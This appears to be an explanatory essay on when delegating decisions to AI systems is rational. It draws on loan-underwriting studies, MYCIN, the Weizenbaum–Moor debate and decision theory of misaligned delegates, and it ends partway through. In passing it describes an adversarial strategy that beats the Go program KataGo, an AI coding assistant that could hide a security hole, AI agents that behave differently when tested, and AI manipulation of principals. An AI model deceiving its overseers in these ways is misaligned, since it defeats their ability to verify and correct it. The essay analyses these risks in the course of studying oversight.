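# When it would be rational to let an AI system make decisions for people

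## The argument and its two conditions

Delegating a decision to an AI system means letting the system choose and act on someone's behalf without that person approving each choice on its merits. A bank does this when it lets a program approve or refuse loan applications that no employee will read. The program is the delegate, which makes the decision, and the bank is the principal, the person or body the delegate decides for. People have always delegated decisions to other people, but they have disputed since at least the 1970s whether and when a machine may be the delegate.

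One common answer is that handing decisions to a machine is absurd until the machine is as capable as a human and people can debug or verify it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. It is reasonable to hand a decision to a system only if the system is at least as good as a human at making it.
2. It is reasonable to hand a decision to a system only if people can find and fix its faults, or can establish beforehand that it will behave well.
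3. For decisions that matter, today's AI systems fail at least one of these tests.
4. So it is unreasonable, for now, to hand them decisions that matter.

Premise 1 is the capability condition and premise 2 is the verification condition. Both concern what a reasonable principal would do, and progress in AI does not affect whether they are true. Premise 3 is an empirical claim that can quickly become outdated, and it may be true for one decision but false for another that the same system could make. Because the two conditions are stated with "only if", failing either one is a reason to refuse to delegate, but meeting both is not yet a reason to agree.

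The argument in this form has no single author, though people have come close to each half of it. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, interviewed researchers about the principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, said that humans need to stay in the loop until it can be shown that leaving humans out is beneficial "more often than not". Taken literally, that is a low standard, since a system that did harm in four cases out of ten would meet it, though Havens also wanted systems to meet it "universally". The philosopher Susan Schneider did not know how people could trust a system vastly smarter than themselves, because the traditional methods of verification seem to fail.

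### As capable as which human?

The phrase "at least as good as a human" doesn't specify which human, at what task, or whether on average or in the worst case. A study of car loans shows how much the answer matters. In 2013, one of the ten largest auto lenders in the United States launched a program to do the work of its underwriters, the employees who decide whether to lend and on what terms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares the program with the underwriters, using applications that the firm randomly assigned to one or the other with even odds. An earlier version of the paper put the sample at 140,000 applications. The program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The program and the underwriters performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky and complicated ones.

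So in ordinary years, a lender could delegate to a program that did as well as its ordinary staff. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compared loans just above and just below the credit scores at which lenders switch to heavier automation. Before COVID-19, the two groups performed about equally. Once the pandemic began, the automated loans defaulted more often than those that humans had approved. The underwriters had started lending smaller sums for shorter periods and gave less weight to credit scores that payment relief had inflated, while the programs kept applying patterns from stable years. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, since nobody assigned the loans at random and the cut-off scores are fairly high on the scale. But when Khoei compared whole lenders, the fully automated ones also did worse, mainly with poorer borrowers.

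Automated underwriting therefore seems to meet the capability condition on average but fail it in the worst case. Which of these should decide the matter depends on the losses the principal can survive. A lender with deep reserves can go by the average over a decade, but one that a single bad year would bankrupt has to go by the bad year. Keeping people as a backup is also hard. Khoei found that lenders using both methods moved work back to their underwriters in the pandemic, but only modestly, because the underwriters were already busy and hiring more took time.

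Language models, the systems behind chatbots, show the same gap between usual and worst performance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of them 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When given four tries at each variant, they got all sixteen answers right for 85.8% of the groups on average.

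That figure is better than it would be if the model's mistakes were independent. In that case, a model that is right 97% of the time would get through sixteen tries without error with probability 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 61%. The real mistakes must therefore cluster on particular questions, which gives a tester some hope of finding them in advance.

The human testers averaged 90.8% on the original question in each group. The best models beat that on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of four people answered correctly and that some earlier model had got wrong. They did not measure how often one person would get sixteen out of sixteen, which is needed to compare people's worst performance with the models'.

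For a principal, the useful comparison is between the AI system and whoever would otherwise decide, which may be an expert, a tired underwriter, or nobody at all. Requiring the system to be as good as the best human specialist would set a standard that almost every human delegate also fails, and no lender hires by that standard.

### Capable but unverified, and the reverse

A system can meet the capability condition and still have a flaw that every attempted repair fails to fix. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. Yet researchers found a strategy that beat it in more than 97% of games, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that an amateur can copy it. The attacker gets the program to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The program misjudges the danger to its ring and loses the ring.

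Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Training the program on examples of the trick stopped the original attack entirely, but the attacker was winning 92% of games again after some further training of its own. After nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, the program still lost 81% of games to a newly trained attacker. Switching to a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. Human novices can learn to avoid the trap from a simple explanation. In Go the weakness only loses games, but a lending program with a similar weakness would approve bad loans for anyone who had heard of the trick.

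Suppose a program grants a loan whenever the applicant's income is ten times the yearly repayments. It easily meets the verification condition, because anyone can read its single rule, correct it, and work out what it will do with every applicant. But its decisions are worse than an experienced underwriter's, because it ignores applicants' other debts and the value of the car.

Companies that build AI also treat the two properties separately. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company would not need such a pause if its models' only problem were limited ability.

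### What counts as verification

People use the word "verify" loosely for several activities that support different conclusions. Debugging means tracing a fault to its cause and correcting it. Testing means running a system on sample cases and counting the errors, and the result holds for cases like those in the sample. Lenders could test their programs on years of past loans, but none of that data came from a pandemic.

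Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, which states exactly what the program must and must not do. The proof covers every input that the specification covers, including ones no tester would have thought of. It does not show that the specification is a good one. For example, a program could be proven never to lend above a set limit even if that limit was badly chosen.

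For open-ended work, the hard part is writing the specification. In the interviews by Conn, the psychologist Joshua Greene imagined telling an employee to go and figure out some problem. Nobody adds that the employee should not murder anyone or spend all the company's money on one small matter, because a human employee already assumes this, but someone writing a specification for a machine has to think of such limits.

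Inspection means examining what happens inside a system as it works. It matters most for trained neural networks, because nobody can debug them line by line. Their behaviour comes from a vast quantity of numbers that a training process adjusted together, rather than from code that a programmer wrote. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate some of that internal activity into readable text, which helps its researchers detect unsafe behaviour.

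Full explanation of how networks work has proved a distant goal, and two leading teams have moved away from it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their group at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to narrower practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written output may catch less. Inspection of this kind falls well short of the verification condition if "establish that it will behave well" means being certain, but it might one day be enough for some decisions if the phrase means having good odds and some warning when things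 go wrong.

### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

Principals sometimes delegate without announcing it or even noticing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and boundaries, but many real handovers are less orderly. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A manager who signs whatever a system proposes has kept only formal authority.

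Decision handoff means letting AI systems actually make decisions, even if a human still formally approves them. A driver who follows every direction from a navigation app has handed over the choice of route while still steering the car. European law has begun to recognize this kind of handoff. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that computes credit scores for lenders. The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that such an agency itself makes an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on its scores. The ruling rested on a finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023). Havens told Conn that handoff comes about because people stop paying attention when they hear that a system works 99% of the time, and they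 struggle to refocus when it fails.

Trust handoff means putting AI systems in a position where they could do serious harm if they chose to, and relying on them not to. Someone who gives a neighbour the house key to water the plants hands over trust but hardly any decisions. A programmer does the same by leaving most of a website's code to an AI assistant that could hide a security hole in it, and not reading the result. The driver with the navigation app hands over decisions but little trust, as long as the worst the app can do is waste an hour.

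*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* traces the distinction between handing over decisions and handing over trust to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own advice on when to do either. The paper adds that AIs might later hand decisions back. Trust may be harder to recover, just as a neighbour who returns a key may have kept a copy. Greater capability is a reason to let a system decide, but in a trust handoff it also increases the harm the system could do, which makes verification more important.

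### Two simple objections

One objection to the argument is that neither condition is necessary. People delegate every day to experts whom they cannot debug and who are not perfectly aligned with them, meaning that the experts' aims differ somewhat from their own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay and a doctor who spends less time on a case than the patient would like. Delegation still makes sense because the expert's competence outweighs the mismatch. The delegate doesn't always have to be the better decision-maker, either. A busy manager passes routine work to a slower junior. And sometimes no human could do the job in time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Conn in 2017, for example, that AIs already made over 85% of all stock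 trades.

A defender of the argument can answer that licensing, colleagues and courts provide some of the verification for doctors, and that a junior's mistakes are usually easy to undo. This is a fair reply, but it means that the two conditions are no longer fixed thresholds. How much capability and checking is enough depends on the stakes and on the alternative.

One could also object that the two conditions together are not sufficient. A lending program could outperform every underwriter and match its specification exactly, while the specification served the lender at the borrowers' expense. Someone may also have to answer for a decision, and the philosopher Patrick Lin warned in the same interviews that without human control it could be unclear who is responsible. The computer scientist Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, went further and held that nobody should program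 a computer to do certain tasks, whereas the philosopher Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, wanted evidence to play a large part in the answer. A defender could define "behave well" broadly enough to cover fairness, responsibility and everything else that might go wrong. Almost everyone would then want the verification condition met, but it would be very hard to check.

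Nine cases, from a medical program of the 1970s to proposals that AI settle moral questions, put both objections to the test.

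## MYCIN and the first dispute over computers as decision makers

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. A team at Stanford developed it during the 1970s, first for infections of the blood and then for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the bacteria, and many of them are not specialists in infection. MYCIN only gave advice, but the advice was good enough that the philosopher James Moor cited it in 1979 as evidence that people can test whether a computer is fit to make a decision. Moor was answering Joseph Weizenbaum, who held that some decisions should never be given to a computer, however well it performed.

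### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules, over 200 when Moor described it and eventually about 450. Each rule stated conditions and a conclusion to draw if they held. One of the simplest ruled out pregnancy if the patient was male, which mattered because some antibiotics are unsafe in pregnancy. Others linked symptoms and test results to particular bacteria.

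The program worked backwards from its goal. To find out whether a certain organism was causing the infection, it looked up the rules that could lead to that conclusion and checked their conditions. If the information needed to check a condition was missing, it looked for other rules that could supply it, and if it found none, it prompted the doctor for the answer.

Medical evidence is seldom conclusive, so each rule carried a number called a certainty factor. The experts who supplied a rule judged how much more strongly they believed its conclusion once they knew that its conditions held. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders' own retrospective, gives a rough formula for evidence that supports a conclusion:

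(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence, and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. Evidence that raised the probability of an infection from 20% to 60% would close half the gap to certainty, giving a factor of 0.5. MYCIN combined the factors of all the rules relevant to an organism and ignored any organism whose total support did not exceed 0.2. It would rarely keep more than half a dozen organisms from a list of 120. It then chose drugs to cover those, taking account of factors such as the patient's allergies and kidney function.

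A doctor could ask why MYCIN needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would display the rules involved. An expert who disagreed could find the rule at fault and change it, but a new rule sometimes caused errors in cases the program had previously got right. The builders therefore recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them all after each change.

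The explanations also had limits. A rule based on a statistical correlation looked the same as one based on a known cause, and many rules left out the biology that connected the evidence to the conclusion. MYCIN's builders also said they could not prove its conclusions correct, because its rules of thumb were not guaranteed to be right.

### Three attempts to score it

In the first formal test, five infectious-disease doctors at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with blood infections and approved just under 75% of it. In a second test, half of the ten judges came from outside Stanford, and the approval rate was again about 75%. Moor cited this second result. The builders found it disappointing. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, their account of the tests, they had wanted a majority of experts to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before any clinic used it.

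However, nobody knew how a human specialist would score. The judges also knew they were marking a computer, and some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard. One objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", though the judges were also working from charts.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a junior specialist (a "fellow"), a trainee doctor and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. The humans could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, then put each case's ten prescriptions in a standard format and random order. Eight meningitis experts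 from other institutions rated every prescription without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most judges approved (out of 10) | Cases where a treatable infection went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
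| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Trainee doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on only ten patients. The test is evidence that MYCIN was about as good as these specialists, but little evidence that it was better. The treating doctors also covered every treatable infection, but they did so by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

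A later analysis of the same data showed how unclear the standard was, since two judges picked at random would disagree about four times in ten on whether a prescription was acceptable. When the eight judges were scored by one another's ratings, they averaged about 70%, and half of them scored higher than every prescriber in the study, including MYCIN. So MYCIN was as capable as specialists at a leading hospital but less so than some of the country's authorities on meningitis.

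All these scores measure agreement with experts, so MYCIN would be scored as right if it made the same mistake as the experts. Its builders considered judging it by patient outcomes but decided against this because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong one.

### Why doctors never used it

MYCIN came close to meeting the capability condition, and people could at least find and fix its faults. Yet it never entered routine use. The team planned to try it on hospital wards but never did, and stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978, the year before the blinded comparison was published.

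Part of the reason was practical. MYCIN needed expensive computers that hospital wards did not have, and it covered too few infections to justify the cost. Doctors also had to answer its questions in a fixed order and could not begin with the facts that seemed most important. Those at Stanford's own hospital may not have needed or wanted the help. Funding for the medical side of the work ran out after three years.

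MYCIN's builders had assumed that doctors would adopt a program that performed well at something doctors often got wrong, an assumption they later called naive. Their survey of doctors confirmed that the program also had to explain its advice, because a doctor has to answer for the prescription and could be negligent in signing one without understanding the alternatives. A principal can therefore have good reasons to turn down a capable system that are unrelated to its accuracy. MYCIN's proposed role was modest, since a doctor would still have approved each prescription.

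### Weizenbaum's objection

While working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated some of a therapist's conversation. He was disturbed by how much people read into it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that however intelligent machines become, some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025).

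Weizenbaum's objection applied however intelligent computers became. In his reply to a hostile review by the computer scientist John McCarthy, he repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer might attain. But he argued that a computer would acquire its knowledge from a different kind of experience than a human being does, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs. It might even reach "correct" decisions as a judge or psychiatrist, but on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". Weizenbaum wanted people to refuse permanently to give computers these tasks, whereas under the capability and verification conditions a principal would wait only until a system was good enough.

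Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy by computer. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that the harm a cure does matters too. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that the practice would spread a damaging picture of what it is to be human.

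Part of this is a prediction that researchers could test by studying the patients. The rest is a moral claim that treating someone as less than a whole person is wrong in itself, whatever the cure rate. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* makes a similar claim about computers' decisions in general. It argues that these decisions need not be morally worse than people's but differ in kind, because a computer without consciousness or feeling cannot grasp the full weight of moral reasons.

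Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, reviewed the book in the year it came out (*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, 1976). He pointed out that people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous units, as in voting. Taken to an extreme, Weizenbaum's objection would also rank the worst human decision maker above the best possible program. Buchanan agreed that managers and doctors had handed some of their responsibility to technology, but he thought a program became less dangerous if it could show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, as his team was trying to make MYCIN do. This helps a doctor who wants to stay responsible for a decision, but it does not answer someone who thinks a machine's reasons are the wrong kind even when everyone can read them.

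### Moor's reply

Moor first addressed the doubt that computers make decisions at all. A checkers program written by Arthur Samuel looked a few moves ahead, evaluated the resulting positions and chose a move, which is as clear a case of deciding as any. It improved with practice until it beat a champion. The ability to make a decision is different from the power to make it. Many people have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. The objection that humans merely use computers to decide confuses the two. When people delegate a decision to a computer, they give it the power to decide and so hand over control.

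Moor considered it an empirical question how well computers make decisions. People can gather evidence about a computer's ability at a given task, and for most tasks in 1979 nobody knew whether computers would ever match humans. He criticized both enthusiasts who treated the question as settled in the computer's favour and sceptics who thought they had ruled out computers ever matching humans.

The kind of evidence needed depends on how clear the standards for a decision are. When they are clear, anyone can later classify each decision as right or wrong. A bet on a horse either wins or loses, and if someone regularly picks winners, it hardly matters whether they can explain how. When the standards are fuzzier, a track record shows less and the justifications matter more. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can judge whether the reasons for each grade are good.

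Choosing an antibiotic falls between the two, since experts disagree about some cases. Moor valued MYCIN because it provided both kinds of evidence. It had a score, and it could justify a particular recommendation to a doctor who had never seen the score.

A third kind of evidence comes from a computer's internal operation, such as the text of its program. Moor thought this evidence useful in practice, especially while developers are still looking for hidden bugs, but not essential in principle, because good enough performance justifies the conclusion that the computer is competent. People routinely judge one another this way, without looking inside anyone's head. A computer also doesn't have to work as a human does, and one that outperforms humans probably works differently.

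Moor gave Weizenbaum the same answer. He objected that Weizenbaum never said whether the unacceptable "bases" were a computer's internal workings or the justifications it could give, and in either case had not shown that they must always be unacceptable. A computer might one day support a verdict with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Being an outsider does not prove incompetence either, since a visiting doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than any of its members.

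The reply is effective against the claim that computers must always decide badly, but less effective against the moral claim about psychotherapy, because a patient could receive competent treatment and still object to a machine as the therapist.

### When good performance is enough

Judging a system competent from its good record is an inductive inference, from observed cases to unobserved ones, and it requires enough cases. MYCIN covered every treatable infection in the blinded test, but a prescriber who missed one infection in five would still have about an 11% chance of getting through ten independent cases without a miss. Yu and colleagues mention several hundred other cases that supported their result but give no scores for them.

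New cases must also resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the system's performance. One of Moor's examples shows how hard this can be to judge. DENDRAL, another Stanford program, could identify the structure of molecules from certain families as well as the best human experts could, but in most of chemistry it was no better than a novice. A human chemist that good with those families would almost certainly know plenty of other chemistry. People can judge a colleague by performance alone partly because they know which human abilities tend to go together. They have no such knowledge of an unfamiliar program, so the comparison with judging other people supports less than Moor wanted.

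MYCIN had a similar gap. When a user asked one version how to treat a type of pneumonia, it displayed a notice that its knowledge was incomplete. It would treat any infection other than meningitis, bladder infections and blood infections as a blood infection. Someone who knew what the rules covered could have predicted this, but a doctor could not have learned it from MYCIN's score on meningitis cases, however high.

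Understanding how a system works internally may therefore be unnecessary for cases like those in the test, but it is one of the best ways to find out which cases those are. Understanding the task can sometimes help in the same way. The rules of checkers never change, for example, but lending conditions do, as the pandemic showed. Predicting a system's performance from a test also requires the system to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. That was a safe assumption for MYCIN, but it is not for some recent AI agents.

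A program's justification for a decision may not show how the program reached it. It could decide a court case by a random draw and then compose an excellent argument for the result. A reader could check whether the verdict was defensible but would learn nothing about how the program would decide the next case. MYCIN's explanations were better evidence of how the program worked internally, because they displayed the rules that had actually produced the recommendation.

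Moor could accept all of this, since he called for rigorous testing and claimed only that internal evidence was unnecessary "in principle". But someone deciding whether to delegate to a computer has only a limited record to go on, so the decision may depend on internal evidence.

### Three dubious maxims

Even a competent computer might be the wrong one to decide. Moor considered and rejected three general rules that would restrict computers.

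The first was that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that chose which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than doctors, the lives saved would outweigh the doctors' wish to make those decisions themselves.

The second maxim, that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently, is close to the capability condition. Moor's counterexamples were dull, slow or dangerous jobs, such as some factory work and long space journeys, where it could be right to accept somewhat worse decisions to spare people the work. These examples show that the maxim fails as a universal rule, but they do not refute a narrower version about life-or-death medical decisions, where Moor agreed that nobody wants the less competent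 party in charge.

The third maxim was that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. Moor imagined a world where computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and accidents rose sharply whenever a passenger took over. In that world, it would be better to remove the passenger's override. The example is a persuasive case against letting passengers take over, but it does not show that a government should give up the power to take the whole system off the road. The government would need that power most if the accident figures turned out to be wrong.

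Moor replaced the maxims with a case-by-case test of whether a computer would serve human goals better than a person would. Nobody can sue a computer or hold it morally responsible, so the people who delegate decisions to it have to keep asking how its competence has been demonstrated and why it is the better choice. He worried that economic pressure would lead them to stop asking.

### The limit on values

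Moor did accept one prohibition, that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values should be, or which of them take priority. He counted human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth among these basic values. People judge every other decision by these values, and by definition there is no further standard for judging the values themselves. People also want computers to serve human ends, so they should not let a computer decide, for example, to promote computers' welfare at humans' expense. He thought people would lose little by the ban, because they rarely change their basic values. He left others to dispute whether AI might one day help to settle such questions.

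Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that a ban on letting computers make decisions about values is impossible to keep, because values are intertwined with the ordinary decisions that computers make.

MYCIN's builders came to realize that its certainty factors did not measure strength of evidence alone. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that when the program recommended treating for streptococcus, it had combined the likelihood of that infection with the risk of leaving it untreated. In theory the builders would have preferred to keep the two apart, but the experts were unwilling or unable to supply the precise figures this required. The numbers in MYCIN's rules therefore contained an answer to a question about priorities, namely how many patients should put up with the side effects of an unnecessary drug so that one fewer infection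 goes untreated.

A defender of the ban can correctly say that the doctors chose those numbers and the program only applied them. But the doctors never stated the trade-off separately, so a patient or a hospital could not easily see it and disagree. In a neural network, training sets the numbers, and no doctor chooses them one by one. A defender could still argue for a weaker rule that people must find and approve a system's value judgements before it decides anything. Even if the system's record was excellent, they would have to examine how it works internally, or at least test how it trades one harm against another.

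## A better-informed adviser with different aims: the decision theory of delegation

The certainty factors in MYCIN mixed up how likely an infection was with how bad it would be to leave it untreated. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, separates the two by giving each state of the world a probability and each outcome a payoff, which measures how good that outcome is for the person concerned. The expected payoff of an option is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A principal can then compare her expected payoff from choosing for herself with her expected payoff from letting a delegate choose.

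A person deciding whether to delegate (the principal) should do so if the delegate knows more and wants the same things. The decision is harder when the delegate knows more but wants something different. *Behavioural feasible set* recounts that the economist Wouter Dessein concluded in 2002 that delegation is efficient only when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Herrmann and colleagues ask how close the preferences must be when the principal is unsure what the delegate wants. They describe a delegate by its accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its alignment and its reach (the range of options open to it).

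### An adviser who sees part of the answer

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box or leave it shut. The box holds a prize worth −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability, and she gets 0 if she leaves it shut. The average value of opening it is (−5 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 2, so if Alice chooses alone, she opens it.

Bob knows more than Alice because he can rule out one of the prize's possible values. If he wants what she wants, he opens the box whenever the two remaining values average more than zero, so he leaves it shut only when they are −5 and 3.

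Now suppose that opening the box also brings Bob either a private benefit of 4 or a private loss of 3. Alice doesn't know which, and considers them equally likely. Bob always opens the box if he gets the benefit, but if he bears the loss, he opens it only when he knows the prize is not −5. The table shows what Alice receives in each of the six equally likely cases.

| Prize | Value Bob rules out | Aligned Bob | Bob with a benefit of 4 | Bob with a cost of 3 |
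|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | | 14/6, or about 2.33 | 12/6, or 2.00 | 11/6, or about 1.83 |

An aligned Bob is worth 2.33 to Alice, so she should let him choose. A Bob with unknown private interests is worth about 1.92 (23/12, the average of the last two columns), so she should choose for herself. This Bob knows as much as the aligned one and more than Alice. If "capable" means well informed, he meets the capability condition, but Alice still shouldn't let him decide.

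Misalignment does harm only when it is large enough to change a decision. A private benefit below 1 or a private cost below 1.5 would not have changed any of Bob's choices, and Alice would still have got 2.33.

Alice doesn't need to be sure of Bob either. Compared with choosing alone, an aligned Bob gains her 4/12 and the other Bob loses her 1/12. She therefore comes out ahead if the chance that he is aligned is better than one in five. More generally, if an aligned delegate would gain the principal G and a misaligned one would lose her L, she should delegate when the probability of alignment is above

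L / (G + L)

This quantifies the verification condition. If a misaligned delegate would do little harm, weak evidence of good aims is enough. If it could do 99 times as much harm as an aligned one could do good, the principal has to be more than 99% sure that the delegate is aligned.

### More options, for better or worse

Herrmann and colleagues isolate the effect of having access to more options by giving Alice and Bob the same beliefs and aims. Alice has access to three boxes, which would pay 2, 0 and −1.67 on average if opened. She leaves the last one shut, so if each box is equally likely to come up, she expects 0.67. Bob has access to those three and two more, which pay 2.5 and 5 on average, so he expects 1.90. Alice does better by letting him act for her, even if he charges her a fee of 1 each time. If Bob's worst option were better than her best, she could gain by delegating to him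 even if he were trying to hurt her.

Extra options carry no risk if the delegate shares the principal's aims and judges the options correctly, because it will pass over the bad ones. Suppose Bob can also open a box that holds −21, 6 or 6, an average of −3. He leaves it shut if he shares Alice's aims, but if opening it gives him a private benefit of 4, he opens it and Alice loses 3 on average. Giving the delegate more options can therefore increase both G and L, and whether this strengthens the case for delegating depends on which grows faster.

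Reach is also separate from knowledge. MYCIN could only display a recommendation. A program with the same medical knowledge that could order the drugs itself would have a longer reach, and its mistakes would affect patients without a doctor approving the orders first. Herrmann and colleagues mention manipulation techniques as an option that an AI system might have and a human principal would lack.

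### Trusting a delegate with every decision

A principal can delegate one kind of decision or all of them. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) studied trust in an expert to make every decision, which they compare to giving someone power of attorney. They asked what a principal must think of an expert to prefer the expert's choice to her own in every possible decision, assuming that both want the same things.

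The answer is a condition called total trust. For every uncertain quantity X and every number t,

E<sub>P</sub>[X | E<sub>D</sub>(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Here E<sub>D</sub>(X) is the delegate's estimate of X, and the left-hand side is the principal's own estimate once she learns that the delegate's estimate is at least t. For example, if she hears that a forecaster expects at least 10 millimetres of rain, she must expect at least 10 millimetres herself. Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal prefers to delegate every decision if and only if she totally trusts the delegate.

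An older rule required the principal to adopt the expert's exact probabilities. This fails when the expert might doubt its own expertise. When the principal supposes that a certain set of opinions is the expert's, she settles a question that a self-doubting expert is still unsure about, so their probabilities cannot match exactly. Total trust allows for such experts because it only requires the principal to end up on the same side of each threshold as the expert.

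A good accuracy score does not guarantee total trust. In a medical version of one of their examples, a doctor knows that 20% of patients with a certain complaint have a disease. An adviser is certain of the disease whenever it is present, but puts the chance at 40% whenever it is absent. The adviser's average squared error, a standard score for forecasts where lower is better, is 0.128, compared with 0.16 for the doctor.

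Suppose treating an ill patient gains 7 points and treating a healthy one loses 3, so treatment is worthwhile above a 30% chance of disease. The adviser's estimate never falls below 40%, so it would treat everyone. If 20 of every 100 patients are ill, that gains 20 × 7 and loses 80 × 3, for a total of −100. The doctor, deciding alone, would treat nobody and score 0. The adviser is more accurate than the doctor but makes worse decisions, because its errors keep every estimate above the 30% threshold.

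Dorst and colleagues found that a principal totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when she expects the expert's estimate to be more accurate than hers on every reasonable measure of accuracy. These include measures that give most weight to errors around one particular threshold. On this reading, the capability condition requires much more than a higher average score on a test.

Herrmann and colleagues then allowed Bob's aims to differ from Alice's. They proved that Alice can prefer to delegate every decision to Bob only if, after learning exactly what he believes and wants, she would find that he shares all her firm preferences between options.

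The proof constructs a decision that Alice should not delegate to Bob. It assumes that there is a state of mind in which Bob would pick option b but Alice, knowing his state of mind, would want a. It then defines two new options that give the same result unless Bob is in that state, in which case one gives a and the other gives b. Bob's choice between them matters only when he is in that state, and then he picks the one that gives b. Alice would therefore do better by picking the other one herself.

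The proof assumes that Bob is certain of his own beliefs and aims, and that the possible decisions include such specially constructed choices. A strong form of the verification condition is therefore close to a theorem for a delegate with authority over everything.

### Why one kind of decision is easier

The trap disappears when the principal delegates only one kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. Her adviser will say either 60% or 40%. She considers the adviser far too cautious, so she will be certain of rain if it says 60% and certain of a dry day if it says 40%.

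She should let the adviser decide whether to buy the ticket, whatever the price. Between 40 and 60 cents, the adviser buys exactly when it is going to rain. Below 40 cents it always buys and above 60 cents it never does, which is what she would have done without advice.

Yet the two still disagree. If the ticket costs 90 cents and the adviser's forecast is 60%, the adviser will refuse it, even though she is now certain it will pay out. Suppose someone designs a 90-cent ticket that is valid only if the adviser's forecast is 60% and is fully refunded otherwise. She expects to make 5 cents from it, but the adviser would turn it down. So she can safely delegate ordinary rain bets, but not every bet someone might devise.

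This supports the common practice of trusting experts only in their own fields, and it counts against requiring verified near-perfect alignment before any delegation. But the principal has to keep the delegate to the kind of decision she meant to hand over, which is harder if the delegate can act widely enough to create other kinds of decisions.

### A delegate that may be friend or foe

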